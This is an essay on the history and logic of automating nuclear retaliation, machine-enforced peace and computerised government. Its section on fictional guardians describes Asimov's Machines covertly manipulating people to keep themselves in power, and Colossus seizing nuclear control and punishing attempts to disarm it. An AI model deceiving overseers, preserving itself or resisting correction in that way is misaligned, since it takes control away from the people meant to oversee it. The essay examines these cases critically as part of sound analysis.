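As with forecasts of war, even a very good warning system will give mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000. Over 100 million days it would produce roughly these results:

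| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 10,000 |
| No alarm | 1 | 99,990,000 |

Only 99 of about 10,099 alarms are real, or about 1 per cent. If a government connected this system directly to its missiles for fifty years, there would be about an 84 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, which would start a war by mistake. The chance of a real attack in the same period would be under 2 per cent.

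Brzezinski counted seven false alarms in about eighteen years. That is about one every 940 days, a much worse rate than the invented system's. If false alarms came that often and the chance of attack were the same, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

A second sensor helps a great deal. If it is as good as the first and its errors are independent, both would detect 98 of the 100 attacks, but both would give a false alarm on only about one of the 100 million peaceful days. An alarm from both would then be real about 99 per cent of the time. This is why American designers combined satellites, which detect heat, with radars, which track solid objects. But as with Condorcet's voters, the result depends on the errors being independent. If the second sensor shared one in ten of the first's false alarms, there would be about 1,000 false double alarms, and fewer than one in ten double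 alarms would be real.

The likelihood that an alarm is real also depends on politics. If a crisis raised the chance of attack that day to one in 1,000, an alarm from a single sensor would be real about 91 per cent of the time. According to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have turned out worse if they had coincided with political tension or a Soviet missile test. An officer would be right to take the same signal more seriously in a crisis, but a crisis is also when a mistake would do most harm. Nobody knows whether the chance of attack on a given day is one in a million or one in 1,000, because there has never been a nuclear attack on a country that could retaliate.

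The human record of judging nuclear alarms looks better than it should because every alarm so far has been false. It shows that trained people can reject bad data, but not that they would recognise a real attack in time.

### The other side: the Vincennes

People can also misread a machine that is working properly. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport in Iran for Dubai. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combined radar tracking with missile control, recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew told the captain that it was a fighter descending towards them. About seven minutes after take-off he fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

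The Navy's investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had led the crew to see what they expected. An advocate of automation could fairly conclude that a program using the recorded altitude would have done better than the men reporting it. *The Importance of History in Technology and Security Policy Analysis* (Elkus, 2015) uses the disaster as a warning about the risks of automating central decisions. Critics of the investigation pointed out that the large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read changing numbers from small displays and work out the trend in their heads.

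Whether a fully automatic ship would have spared the airliner depends on its rules. A program that fired only at descending aircraft would have spared it, but one that fired at any aircraft that came within a certain distance and ignored radio warnings would have shot it down, since the pilots did not answer the Navy's calls. The case is good evidence for premise 2, that people err under stress, but we cannot infer from it which of these rules a navy would have written.

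### Perimeter

A stronger argument for automation is that it can give leaders more time. By the early 1980s Soviet radars and satellites could give 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an American attack. But the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe, and according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, these could hit hardened targets in the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes. Soviet leaders might be dead before they could decide anything, and if they expected that, even a doubtful warning would put them under great pressure to fire at once.

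The Soviet military built a system called Perimeter to make sure that it could retaliate even then. As the National Security Archive's account of 2012 and other accounts describe it, the system worked roughly like this:

1. Senior leaders switched it on in a crisis.
2. It checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. It checked whether it could still communicate with the political and military leadership.
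4. If there had been explosions and it could not, a few officers in a deep bunker gained the authority to act.
5. They launched special rockets, which flew over the country and sent launch orders by radio to the missiles in their silos.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, argued that a leader who trusted the system could answer a doubtful warning by switching it on and waiting. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and Perimeter would not retaliate. If it was real, the country would still retaliate after the leader was dead. In Yarynich's view, Perimeter left the judgement to the leader and removed a reason for him to rush it.

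Accounts conflict about how much of this was automatic. The journalist David Hoffman wrote in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners considered a version without people but built the one with officers in a bunker. Some former Soviet officials told an American contractor in the early 1990s that sensors could trigger the command rockets once someone had switched the system on. Another said that the general staff had rejected a fully automatic version. They may have been describing different designs, and the Russian government has not released documents that would resolve the conflict.

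The officers in the bunker may not have been much of a safeguard, because they would have been cut off from everyone who could tell them what was going on and would have had orders for exactly that situation. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied nuclear command, was uneasy that the system's launch orders involved so few people and so much automation.

The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter an enemy that didn't know about it. Secrecy did not weaken Yarynich's argument that the system would make Soviet leaders feel less hurried, because only they needed to know about it. A false reading would have weakened it. A nuclear accident combined with a communications failure might have met the same conditions as an attack, and only a real war could have shown how the whole system would behave in one.

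### Parnas and the software nobody could test

In March 1983 Reagan proposed a defence that would shoot down Soviet missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space. The programme, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative, would have had to detect thousands of missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons and check whether they had hit, all within half an hour. Only computers could do most of that, and early estimates put the software at about ten million lines of code.

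The computer scientist David Parnas joined a panel advising the programme on this software, and resigned in June 1985. He had worked on military software for years and did not object to it in general. In "Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems", which he published that year, he argued that nobody could ever trust this program:

1. An engineer can test a bridge with a few loads and infer how it will bear the ones in between. A program can go wrong at one value and work perfectly at the next, so testing a few cases says little about the rest.
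2. A large program has far too many possible states for anyone to test them all, or to prove mathematically that it is correct.
3. Programmers therefore make software reliable by using it under real conditions, finding the errors and correcting them.
4. The first real use of this program would be a nuclear attack, with an enemy trying to defeat it by methods that the programmers could not know in advance.
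5. The battle would be over before anyone could correct an error.

He argued that nobody would have good reason to believe the program would work, so no government could safely give up its missiles or change its strategy because of it. He did not claim that the program would certainly fail.

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport group, answered in a report at the end of 1985. The group agreed that a single, tightly coordinated program would be a mistake, but argued that designers could divide the defence into many groups of weapons that fought almost independently. Each would need simpler software, and a failure in one would not disable the others. Engineers could test a group thoroughly and simulate the whole system. Other supporters of the project pointed out that the American telephone network ran on enormous programs and was very reliable. They added that a defence did not have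 to be perfect, since stopping half the warheads would still spoil an attacker's plans.

The telephone comparison is the weakest of these replies, because engineers could watch the network carry millions of real calls every day and repair what went wrong. Dividing the system up is a better answer, and it would have reduced the damage from a single bug. But separate groups running the same software can share the same mistake, and a simulation contains only the enemy tactics its designers have thought of. Accepting an imperfect defence also means giving up Reagan's hope of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", since a defence that might stop half of them, or none, could not do that.

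NORAD's warning system, which had 84 computers and more than ten million instructions, illustrates Parnas's third step. According to Hart and Goldwater, planners conceived it in 1968 and NORAD brought it on line in 1979, but its test messages looked like attack warnings, and nobody corrected this danger until a chip failed in 1980. Using the system exposed the fault, and engineers could fix it because no war had started in the meantime. The government ended the Strategic Defense Initiative in its original form in 1993, so nobody found out whether its software would have worked. Later, much smaller missile defences have shot down real missiles, which gives their engineers the experience Parnas said was necessary, but not experience of an attack by thousands of missiles.

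### Promises of human control

Governments now say fairly consistently that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision, and Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the United States and China had done so together. Weeks later, Congress wrote a similar principle into the annual defence law.

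These are policy statements, and none provides for inspection. A government could hardly prove to a rival that its launch system needs a human order without revealing how to disrupt the system. The two leaders also gave up little by making the promise in Lima, because both already had good reasons to keep the decision for themselves. The promise may mainly make it more embarrassing for either government to make an exception.

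Debate at the United Nations has moved from the launch decision to the whole system of nuclear command. In late 2025 a large majority of states in the General Assembly supported a resolution on the risks of integrating artificial intelligence into nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against it. The resolution covered far more than the launch decision, so their votes do not mean that they want machines to launch missiles.

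A few people have asked for more automation. In a 2019 article, the American defence writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needed its own "dead hand" because hypersonic and stealthy missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. They suggested an artificial intelligence (AI) system that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions the president had already made. General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's AI centre, said soon afterwards that nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated to use AI.

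Lowther and McGiffin were worried about the same shortage of time as the builders of Perimeter. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, waited until nuclear weapons had exploded. Their remedy would respond to a detected attack, so it would depend on sensors like those that registered the moon, a falling rocket and sunlit clouds as missiles. Submarines at sea already offer another way to retaliate after an attack without relying on a warning.

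Militaries are mostly interested in using artificial intelligence to advise, by sorting sensor data or drafting options. A promise that a person will make the final decision does little to limit this use, which Podvig thinks could still cause trouble. In June 1980, SAC could telephone NORAD, whose officers could look at the sensors and say that nothing was there. Podvig asks readers to imagine that the screen had shown a sophisticated program's assessment instead of a row of numbers. Calling NORAD might not have helped, because its officers might not have known how the program had reached that assessment.

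## Could a machine enforce peace?

The builders of Perimeter wanted to guarantee retaliation for an attack on their own country. A more ambitious idea is a machine that would automatically punish any aggressor, and that nobody could call off. If every government knew that punishment was certain, none would start a war, and the machine would never have to act. Nobody has built one, but in 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement in law, and by 1960 Herman Kahn had described such a machine to show what was wrong with it.

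### Punishment without a veto

On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for controlling atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. In the speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium, run every plant that made dangerous amounts of bomb material, and license and inspect all other atomic activity. Because only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found anyone else running one would know it was a violation without having to work out what the plant was for.

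The Acheson-Lilienthal report, an earlier State Department study, had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted punishment to be swift and sure. Any of the five great powers could veto it under the United Nations Charter, so he proposed removing that veto where atomic weapons were concerned. He warned that "the bomb does not wait upon debate" and that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year.

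Under the Baruch Plan, governments would still vote on whether somebody had broken the rules, so no machine was involved. The Soviet Union expected to lose those votes. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which is sympathetic to the Soviet side, argues that the United States clearly had the majority. Peter Kihss (1946) of the *New York Herald Tribune* reported that ten members voted for the commission's report in December, and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. To Soviet leaders, giving up the veto meant letting the United States and its friends decide when to punish them.

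The two governments also disagreed about who should disarm first. Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow. If Baruch's plan had broken down halfway, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. A similar breakdown in Gromyko's plan might have left the United States with its bombs destroyed and no reliable way to find a secret Soviet programme.

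Gromyko rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts", as quoted by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the commission's vote could not save the plan because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. Better terms might not have saved it either. The Soviet Union was working on its own bomb, and the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* finds that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

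The idea had plenty of supporters elsewhere. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's review of the years 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. But Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who had warmly applauded Baruch's speech were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic". They had good reason to. Baruch left the penalties for later negotiation, and although an embargo might have been enough against a small country, punishing the Soviet Union would probably have meant war. Even if removing the veto made that war legal, enforcement would still have depended on governments being willing to fight.

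Diplomats later found a way around the veto in one case. When the Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, it decided that the sanctions would return thirty days after a complaint from a party to the deal, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. That vote could be vetoed, so no single permanent member could prevent the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later. But even an automatic penalty needs governments to carry it out, and Russia and China said the European move had no legal force.

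### Kahn's ideal deterrent

A machine with its own weapons would not need their help. Kahn (1960), in an article for the journal *Daedalus*, imagined spending $10 billion on a device that could destroy the earth. Its owners would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer, which would receive signals from thousands of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set the device off. Kahn called this the Doomsday Machine, and judged it by six properties that a deterrent ought to have:

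| Property | Kahn's judgement of the machine |
|---|---|
| Frightening | As frightening as anything anyone could devise |
| Inexorable | Almost impossible to destroy, with no operator who might lose his nerve |
| Persuasive | Even the most simple-minded could understand it |
| Cheap | Probably, compared with existing weapons |
| Not prone to accidents | Safer than missiles and bombers on alert, but still not safe enough |
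| Controllable | No |

Kahn thought the machine would probably beat any rival on every property except the last. The bombs' electromagnetic waves would reach it before the shock waves, so it could fire before an attack destroyed it. It would have few parts that could fail. Enemy threats or pity might stop a president from retaliating, but would not affect the machine.

He rejected it because, if deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people and "kill them too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. Giving the decision back to people would not solve this, because no country would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. He believed that most leaders would sooner surrender or accept a large risk of surprise attack than buy such a machine.

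*Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) is an excerpt from *On Thermonuclear War*, published in Air Force Magazine. In a note, the editor corrects the common belief that Kahn wanted to build the machine. Kahn was arguing against the view that any nuclear war must be total. He thought American policy had come very close to a milder version of the machine, in which each side left its people undefended and both would die if deterrence failed. He suggested that anyone who found the machine absurd should ask how many deaths they would risk for deterrence. Senior officers rejected the machine when he described it to them, but some scientists and engineers were attracted to it, which worried him.

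The machine as described would answer only a nuclear attack. To make it enforce peace more generally, Kahn imagined giving the computer full information about world affairs and a "Soviet Criminal Code", a detailed list of everything the Soviet Union must not do. Any violation would end the world. He foresaw two problems:

1. The Soviet Union would hurry to build its own machine and publish its own code. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build such a machine.
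2. Nobody could write a code that covered every provocation without ambiguity, and the first disagreement about its meaning would be the last.

Suppose the code forbids blocking the road to West Berlin, and a Soviet guard stops an American convoy for an hour because he says its papers are wrong. Diplomats could argue over whether this counts as blocking the road, and arguing might ease the tension. The computer would have to apply one interpretation at once, and the Soviet government might not learn which one until the machine fired.

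Evidence of a violation can be as ambiguous as the rule. In *Herman Kahn*, a collection of highlights from Kahn's books, John Wohlstetter (2010) quotes Kahn's warning that a country caught cheating on an arms agreement will exploit any doubt, claim that its accuser invented the evidence, or say that the other side cheated first. A computer programmed to ignore such claims would also ignore them when they were true.

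A machine owned by one country might not keep the peace. Kahn worried that an ambitious government, protected by the machine from direct attack, could bully its neighbours and threaten anyone who came to their aid.

### The secret machine

Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) made the device Soviet. Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, names Kahn among Kubrick's inspirations, and P. D. Smith, a historian of superweapons, says the physicist Leo Szilard had a little-known part in inspiring the film's machine. In the film, a rogue American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador reveals that any nuclear attack on his country will set off a machine that nobody can switch off. His government had planned to announce the machine the following Monday. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, says the machine serves no purpose if it is kept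 secret.

He is right, because a threat can only influence people who know about it. Until the announcement, the machine added a way for the world to end without giving anyone a reason to be careful. Perimeter's secrecy had the same drawback.

Announcing the machine would have deterred the Americans only if they believed the announcement, and any government can claim to own an unstoppable machine. Letting foreign inspectors examine the sensors and wiring would be more convincing, but might also teach them how to disable the machine. The machine in the film also responds the same way to an attack ordered by the president and one launched against his wishes, even though the two governments are on the telephone trying to stop the bombers together.

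### When automation raises the risk

Suppose the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack is 1 per cent a year, and an automatic guardian would cut it to 0.1 per cent by making punishment certain. The guardian might also fire by accident. For simplicity, the table assumes that no accidental war could happen without it (all the figures are invented):

| | Deliberate attack, per year | Accidental firing, per year | Total, per year | Over fifty years |
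|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 1% | 0% | 1% | about 39% |
| Fairly reliable guardian | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% | about 26% |
| Less reliable guardian | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.6% | about 55% |

Both guardians deter attacks equally well, but the less reliable one causes enough accidents to make war more likely overall. The fairly reliable one makes war less likely, even though five out of six of the remaining wars would start by accident. Automation cuts the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by 0.9 percentage points, so it is worthwhile here only if the yearly chance of an accidental war stays below 0.9 per cent.

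Nobody could find out beforehand which guardian they were getting. The guardian would have to run for about 330 years without an accident to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that accidents were rarer than 0.9 per cent a year. Engineers could test the parts much faster, but NORAD's false alarms came from the moon and a test message, which nobody had thought to test for. The 1 per cent figure for the risk that the guardian is meant to remove is also a guess.

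The size of the war matters as well as its likelihood. Kahn wrote that the West reluctantly accepted the possibility of one or two hundred million deaths if deterrence failed. A 1 per cent annual chance of 200 million deaths averages 2 million deaths a year. The Doomsday Machine would kill all of the world's three billion people, so even the remaining 0.1 per cent chance of deliberate attack would average 3 million. On these figures, the machine would cause more deaths on average than having no machine, even if it never fired by accident. A smaller automatic punishment could still lower the average.

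Kahn also found that people dislike accidents more than the totals alone would justify. According to John Wohlstetter's collection, he asked people to choose between a force that no enemy could destroy but that had a 1 per cent risk of starting an accidental war, and one that was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack. Most chose the second. They may have thought a clever attack very unlikely, but they may also have felt that a government is more to blame for a war its own equipment starts.

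Thomas Schelling thought governments could lower both risks without automation. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960), he argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A meteor on a radar screen leads to war only if somebody decides to fire, and people decide in a hurry because they think striking first is a huge advantage. If a country's weapons could survive an attack, its leaders could wait for better evidence. Automatic punishment would take away their chance to wait, so a meteor mistaken for a missile could start a war without anyone deciding to fire.

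### Four imaginary guardians

Films and novels can make an assumption clear enough to test, though they cannot show whether a machine guardian would work, because their writers decide the outcome. In *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), a visitor from space called Klaatu says that other planets ended war by creating robot police with absolute and irrevocable power to punish aggression, and have lived in peace ever since. He warns that humans may run their own planet as they like, but if they take their violence into space, the robots will burn the earth to a cinder.

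The planets that built the robots presumably agreed to obey them, but the humans get an ultimatum. Hobbes would have thought an ultimatum good enough, because he held that where there is no common power to judge, a promise made out of fear still binds, as when a prisoner promises to pay a ransom. But fear gives people a reason to obey only while they think they would lose a fight. Like Wells's airmen, the planets rule because they have the weapons, and an Earth that expected to build a better robot would have good reason to try.

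The film also contradicts Klaatu's claim that nobody can revoke the robots' power. When soldiers kill him, his robot Gort begins to attack, and it stops only because a woman named Helen says three words that Klaatu taught her. Without those words, the soldiers' mistake might have led Gort to destroy the earth.

Isaac Asimov removed the threat in his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). Computers called the Machines manage the economy of a united world, and their design forbids them to harm people. Small problems appear, such as a surplus of steel and a delay in building a canal. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects that opponents of the Machines are ignoring the Machines' instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin thinks the Machines allow for disobedience and are causing the problems on purpose to push their opponents out of important jobs. In her view, they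 have concluded that humanity would suffer without them, so they must protect themselves in order to protect humanity.

Calvin is delighted, but she has no way of checking that the Machines are right. The surpluses and delays could come from a broken Machine or from a wise one with a secret plan. She can't treat any bad result as evidence against the Machines, because it may be part of a good plan. Asimov's story also undermines the claim that a machine has no interests of its own. His Machines start without ambition, but anything that has to protect people for ever will have a reason to keep itself in power.

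Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, wrote about advice rather than force. In "The Voice of the Dolphins" (1961), American and Soviet scientists at an institute in Vienna announce that they have learned to talk to dolphins, and that dolphins are cleverer than people. The dolphins' discoveries win Nobel Prizes and make the institute rich, and their political advice eventually helps bring about disarmament. By the end the dolphins are dead and the records have burned. The narrator reports doubts about whether anyone ever talked to the dolphins, so the scientists may have thought of everything themselves.

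Szilard's joke is that people accept the same advice once they think it comes from someone who is neither American nor Russian. There is some sense in that, since a rival's proposal may be a trick. But the dolphins' neutrality depended entirely on the scientists who claimed to translate for them. A computer that recommended a peace treaty would have the same weakness, because its programmers could have chosen the answer, and people who trusted the computer to be impartial would have less reason to check. The deception in the story, if it was one, does good, but somebody else could use the same deception to recommend a war.

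The computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, can launch missiles as well as give advice. In the film, the United States gives Colossus control of its nuclear weapons and seals it inside a mountain so that no enemy or traitor can interfere with it. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar computer, and the two link up. When the alarmed governments cut the connection, both computers launch missiles, and the leaders give in too late to save a Soviet town. Later, technicians secretly try to disarm the missiles during maintenance.

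In a broadcast to the world, Colossus announces that it was built to prevent war and has succeeded. It then reveals that it knows about the sabotage, and explodes two of the missiles in their silos. The claim of success is true by its instructions, because the governments can no longer fight each other. The people who wrote those instructions had already made the machine's mountain impossible to enter when they noticed that they had left out everything else they cared about, including who would give the orders.

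### Correcting what nobody can stop

Automatic enforcement would therefore need at least four things:

1. The guardian must detect aggression correctly, including when someone is trying to deceive it.
2. Its rule must forbid the right acts, in words or measurements that leave no room for dispute.
3. The governments subject to the rule must agree on who writes it.
4. Somebody must be able to correct the guardian when the detection or the rule turns out to be wrong.

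Better sensors would help with detection, and a narrow rule, such as one about nuclear explosions, is easier to write than Kahn's criminal code. Baruch failed to meet the third condition, but the superpowers later agreed on some rules, including the 1963 test ban. The fourth condition differs from the others because meeting it removes what was supposed to make the guardian effective.

A guardian that nobody can call off deters attackers because they have no one to bribe, threaten or persuade. If an officer can cancel the punishment, an attacker can hope that he will. The officer might well do so, since by then retaliation would save nobody. Kahn made this point, in a passage that John Wohlstetter quotes, about a president whose anger had cooled after an attack. But nobody could stop the guardian from punishing by mistake, and it would treat an officer trying to report a false alarm exactly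 like one acting under an enemy's threats.

Delaying any order to cancel by, say, thirty days would solve part of this. An attacker could not escape punishment by threatening the people in charge, because the guardian would fire long before their order took effect. Those people could still correct a badly written rule if they noticed the problem a month before it mattered. The delay would not help with a false alarm, though, which somebody has to correct within minutes.

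Alternatively, the guardian could cancel the punishment only if both rival governments agreed. After a false alarm, both would want to cancel, but they might not reach each other in time. After a real attack, the aggressor would agree at once and could threaten to destroy more cities unless the victim agreed too. The punishment would again depend on what frightened leaders decided within a few minutes, and the guardian was meant to prevent that.

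The conflict is much less serious if the punishment is reversible. A government can apologise for mistaken trade sanctions and pay compensation. A 1994 US law required sanctions against any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that tested a nuclear weapon, and did not let the president waive them. India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998 anyway. American farmers risked losing wheat sales to Pakistan, so by July Congress had exempted food exports. In October it allowed the president to waive most of the other sanctions for a year.

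## Could a computer run a government?

An automatic guardian would need only a short list of rules, but a government makes thousands of decisions a week, from the price of bread to the route of a railway. In a 1948 article, Dominique Dubarle asked whether a machine might make them. Engineers later tried to build parts of such a machine in the Soviet Union and Chile, and in 2025 Albania's prime minister gave a chatbot the title of minister. No computer has yet governed a country. The systems that came closest gathered figures, passed on messages or helped people fill in forms, while politicians made the decisions.

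### Dubarle's governing machine

Dubarle was a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic. He was reviewing *Cybernetics*, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave that name to a new field, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and societies. *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group hostile to computerised government, reprints the whole review.

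Dubarle listed machines that already existed or that he expected soon. They would turn print into sound for the blind, search the world's libraries, aim anti-aircraft guns, run the accounts of a postal bank and beat an average player at chess. Each took in data, worked through a set problem and produced an answer, which it might then act on. He thought their arrival probably mattered more than the atomic bomb.

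Dubarle had two reasons for thinking that machines might be suited to politics. First, large groups of people behave with some statistical regularity, and a machine can work with probabilities. The predictor on an anti-aircraft gun, for example, calculates where the aircraft will most likely be, even though the pilot's next turn is uncertain. Second, politics resembled the games that John von Neumann had analysed, although with many players and incomplete rules. A machine might therefore collect information about production and markets, allow for people's average psychology, and calculate which decision would probably turn out best. Dubarle imagined it making up for the evident shortcomings of politicians.

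He added "for good or ill, who knows?" and went on to describe a trap, so quoting only the earlier passage makes him sound like an enthusiast. The machine would make the state the best-informed player in every game, and its opponents could choose only between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan. The state would not need violence. For example, if it knew when a strike would begin and how long each striker's savings would last, it could fill its warehouses beforehand and wait for the strikers to run out of money.

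Dubarle remarked that lovers of "le meilleur des mondes" had plenty to dream about. The phrase is the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel about a contented and completely controlled society. The English translation that Wiener later printed has "the best of worlds", so English readers could easily miss the joke.

He also doubted that the machine would come soon, because it would need a huge amount of information and because people change how they behave as the game goes on, partly in response to the results. His example was the American presidential election a few weeks earlier, in which the Gallup poll had wrongly predicted that Harry Truman would lose.

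Publishing a forecast can even make it wrong. Suppose 62 per cent of voters favour a candidate, but she loses one point of support for every two points above 50 that a published forecast gives her. If a newspaper forecasts 62 per cent, she loses 6 points and gets 56. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that a forecaster can allow for this, provided that voters' reactions vary smoothly with the forecast. Here, if the newspaper forecast 58 per cent, she would lose 4 points and get exactly 58. But the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react, and Dubarle worried that this keeps changing.

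He saw only two ways to make the predictions stable. Most people might remain unaware of what the skilled players were doing, perhaps because those players kept them that way, or people might willingly leave the game to a few leaders with arbitrary privileges. Either way, he feared a world state in which deliberate injustice was the only possible basis for the "statistical happiness of the masses". He wrote that any clear-sighted person would find such a state worse than hell.

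Dubarle did not define statistical happiness, but an average can hide misery. If people rate their lives from 0 to 10, a country where everyone answers 7 has the same average as one where 70 per cent answer 10 and 30 per cent answer 0. A machine instructed to keep the average at 7 would treat both countries as equally well governed.

In *La machine à gouverner*, the philosopher Triclot (2010) therefore reads the article as a dystopia. He thinks its picture of the computer as an administrator also reflected French engineering, because Louis Couffignal, who was building France's main computing machine, had modelled it on an office of human calculators. By September 1950 Dubarle was calmer, and wrote in the journal *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

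### Wiener's nearer danger

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) called the review very penetrating and answered it. He had been discussing Claude Shannon's suggestion that a chess-playing machine might be a step towards one that evaluated military situations, and he thought this danger was imminent.

Wiener was not afraid that the governing machine would take control of humanity by itself, because it was far too crude. He feared that one person or group would use it to control everybody else. Leaders might not even need the machine, if they adopted political methods as narrow and as indifferent to human possibilities as if someone had conceived them mechanically. He thought a machine could dominate only a society whose members had stopped differing from one another. (He later warned as well about machines that follow their instructions too literally.)

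Computers are much more capable now, but this does not weaken his main point, since a better forecasting machine would be more useful to whoever controlled it. In 1980 Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the French school for senior civil servants, made a related argument in *Le Monde*, which Pièces et main d’œuvre also reprint. He wrote that the average French person already appeared in two hundred files and that computers made it harder to get around the rules. But people always choose the questions the machine answers. Kalfon thought that officials who hid behind a machine's supposed authority were abandoning freedom.

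### A network for the Soviet economy

The Soviet government had an unusually strong reason to want a governing machine, because it was trying to plan a whole economy by hand. Officials in Moscow told factories what to make and where to send it, and every order affected other orders.

Suppose that making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal uses up a tenth of a tonne of steel in rails and tools. The country needs 95 tonnes of steel for building. If the planners order only 95 tonnes, they will run short, because the mines need some of that steel. They should order 100 tonnes of steel and 50 tonnes of coal. The mines then use 5 tonnes of the steel, which leaves 95 for building. A planner can work this out on paper for two products, but the Soviet economy had millions.

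Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, warned in the early 1960s that if planning kept growing at the same rate, it would occupy the entire adult population by 1980. Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, had suggested in 1959 that civilian planners share the military's computers. The army refused, and Kitov lost his post and his party membership.

Glushkov's own plan, later known by its Russian initials as OGAS, had three levels:

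1. Terminals at up to 20,000 factories and other workplaces would record production, stocks and orders.
2. Up to 200 computer centres in the larger cities would gather and process these records.
3. A main centre in Moscow would use the results to prepare and adjust the national plan.

Telephone lines would connect the levels, and Glushkov wanted authorised users to be able to contact one another without going through Moscow. He also wanted to replace cash with electronic payments, but the president of the Academy of Sciences advised him to drop this as too controversial. He estimated that the whole system would cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and return about five times as much. He warned that it would be harder to build than the space and atomic programmes combined.

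Alexei Kosygin, who became prime minister in 1964, was interested in the network, but the ministries could not agree on who should run it. Both the Central Statistical Administration, which already collected the country's economic figures, and Gosplan, the state planning committee, wanted control. Other ministries had reasons to oppose any network. A minister could bargain for an easy target if he alone knew how much his factories could produce, and a factory manager could hide spare materials from the minister for the same reason.

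On 1 October 1970 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, considered the plan. According to Glushkov's memoirs, Kosygin and Leonid Brezhnev were both away, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, spoke against it. He described a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer switched lights and music on and off so that the hens laid more eggs, and suggested the country start with something simple like that. The Politburo let individual ministries build their own computer systems but did not approve the national network. The ministries bought different machines and wrote different programs, so many of their systems could not exchange data.

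In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters compares this with the ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet. He argues that the American project had steady government money and cooperative researchers, while the Soviet ministries competed like private companies. This fits Glushkov's story well, though he had an obvious reason to blame his opponents. The network might have failed even with the ministries' support, because the cost was enormous and Soviet computers were scarce and unreliable. The plan also gave managers no new reason to be honest, and if they had gone on hiding materials, the computers in Moscow would still have received false figures.

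### Hayek's argument about knowledge

Even honest managers might not have been able to tell Moscow what it needed to know. Friedrich Hayek, the economist who criticised Comte's engineers, explained why in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). He argued that the facts planners need are scattered among millions of people, though economists wrote as if planners would start with all of them and only have to calculate the best plan. Much of what each person knows concerns a particular time and place. A shipper, for example, knows which cargo vessel is leaving half empty this week, but the vessel will have sailed before a statistician adds it to a monthly total.

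Some of this knowledge is also hard to put into words. An experienced mechanic may hear that a machine is about to break down and stop it, but be unable to describe the sound on a form.

Hayek thought prices made it unnecessary to collect all the facts in one place. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, its price rises. People who use tin then use less of it without knowing why the price rose, and makers of substitutes produce more. Each of them can act on their own knowledge because the price reflects enough of what everyone else knows.

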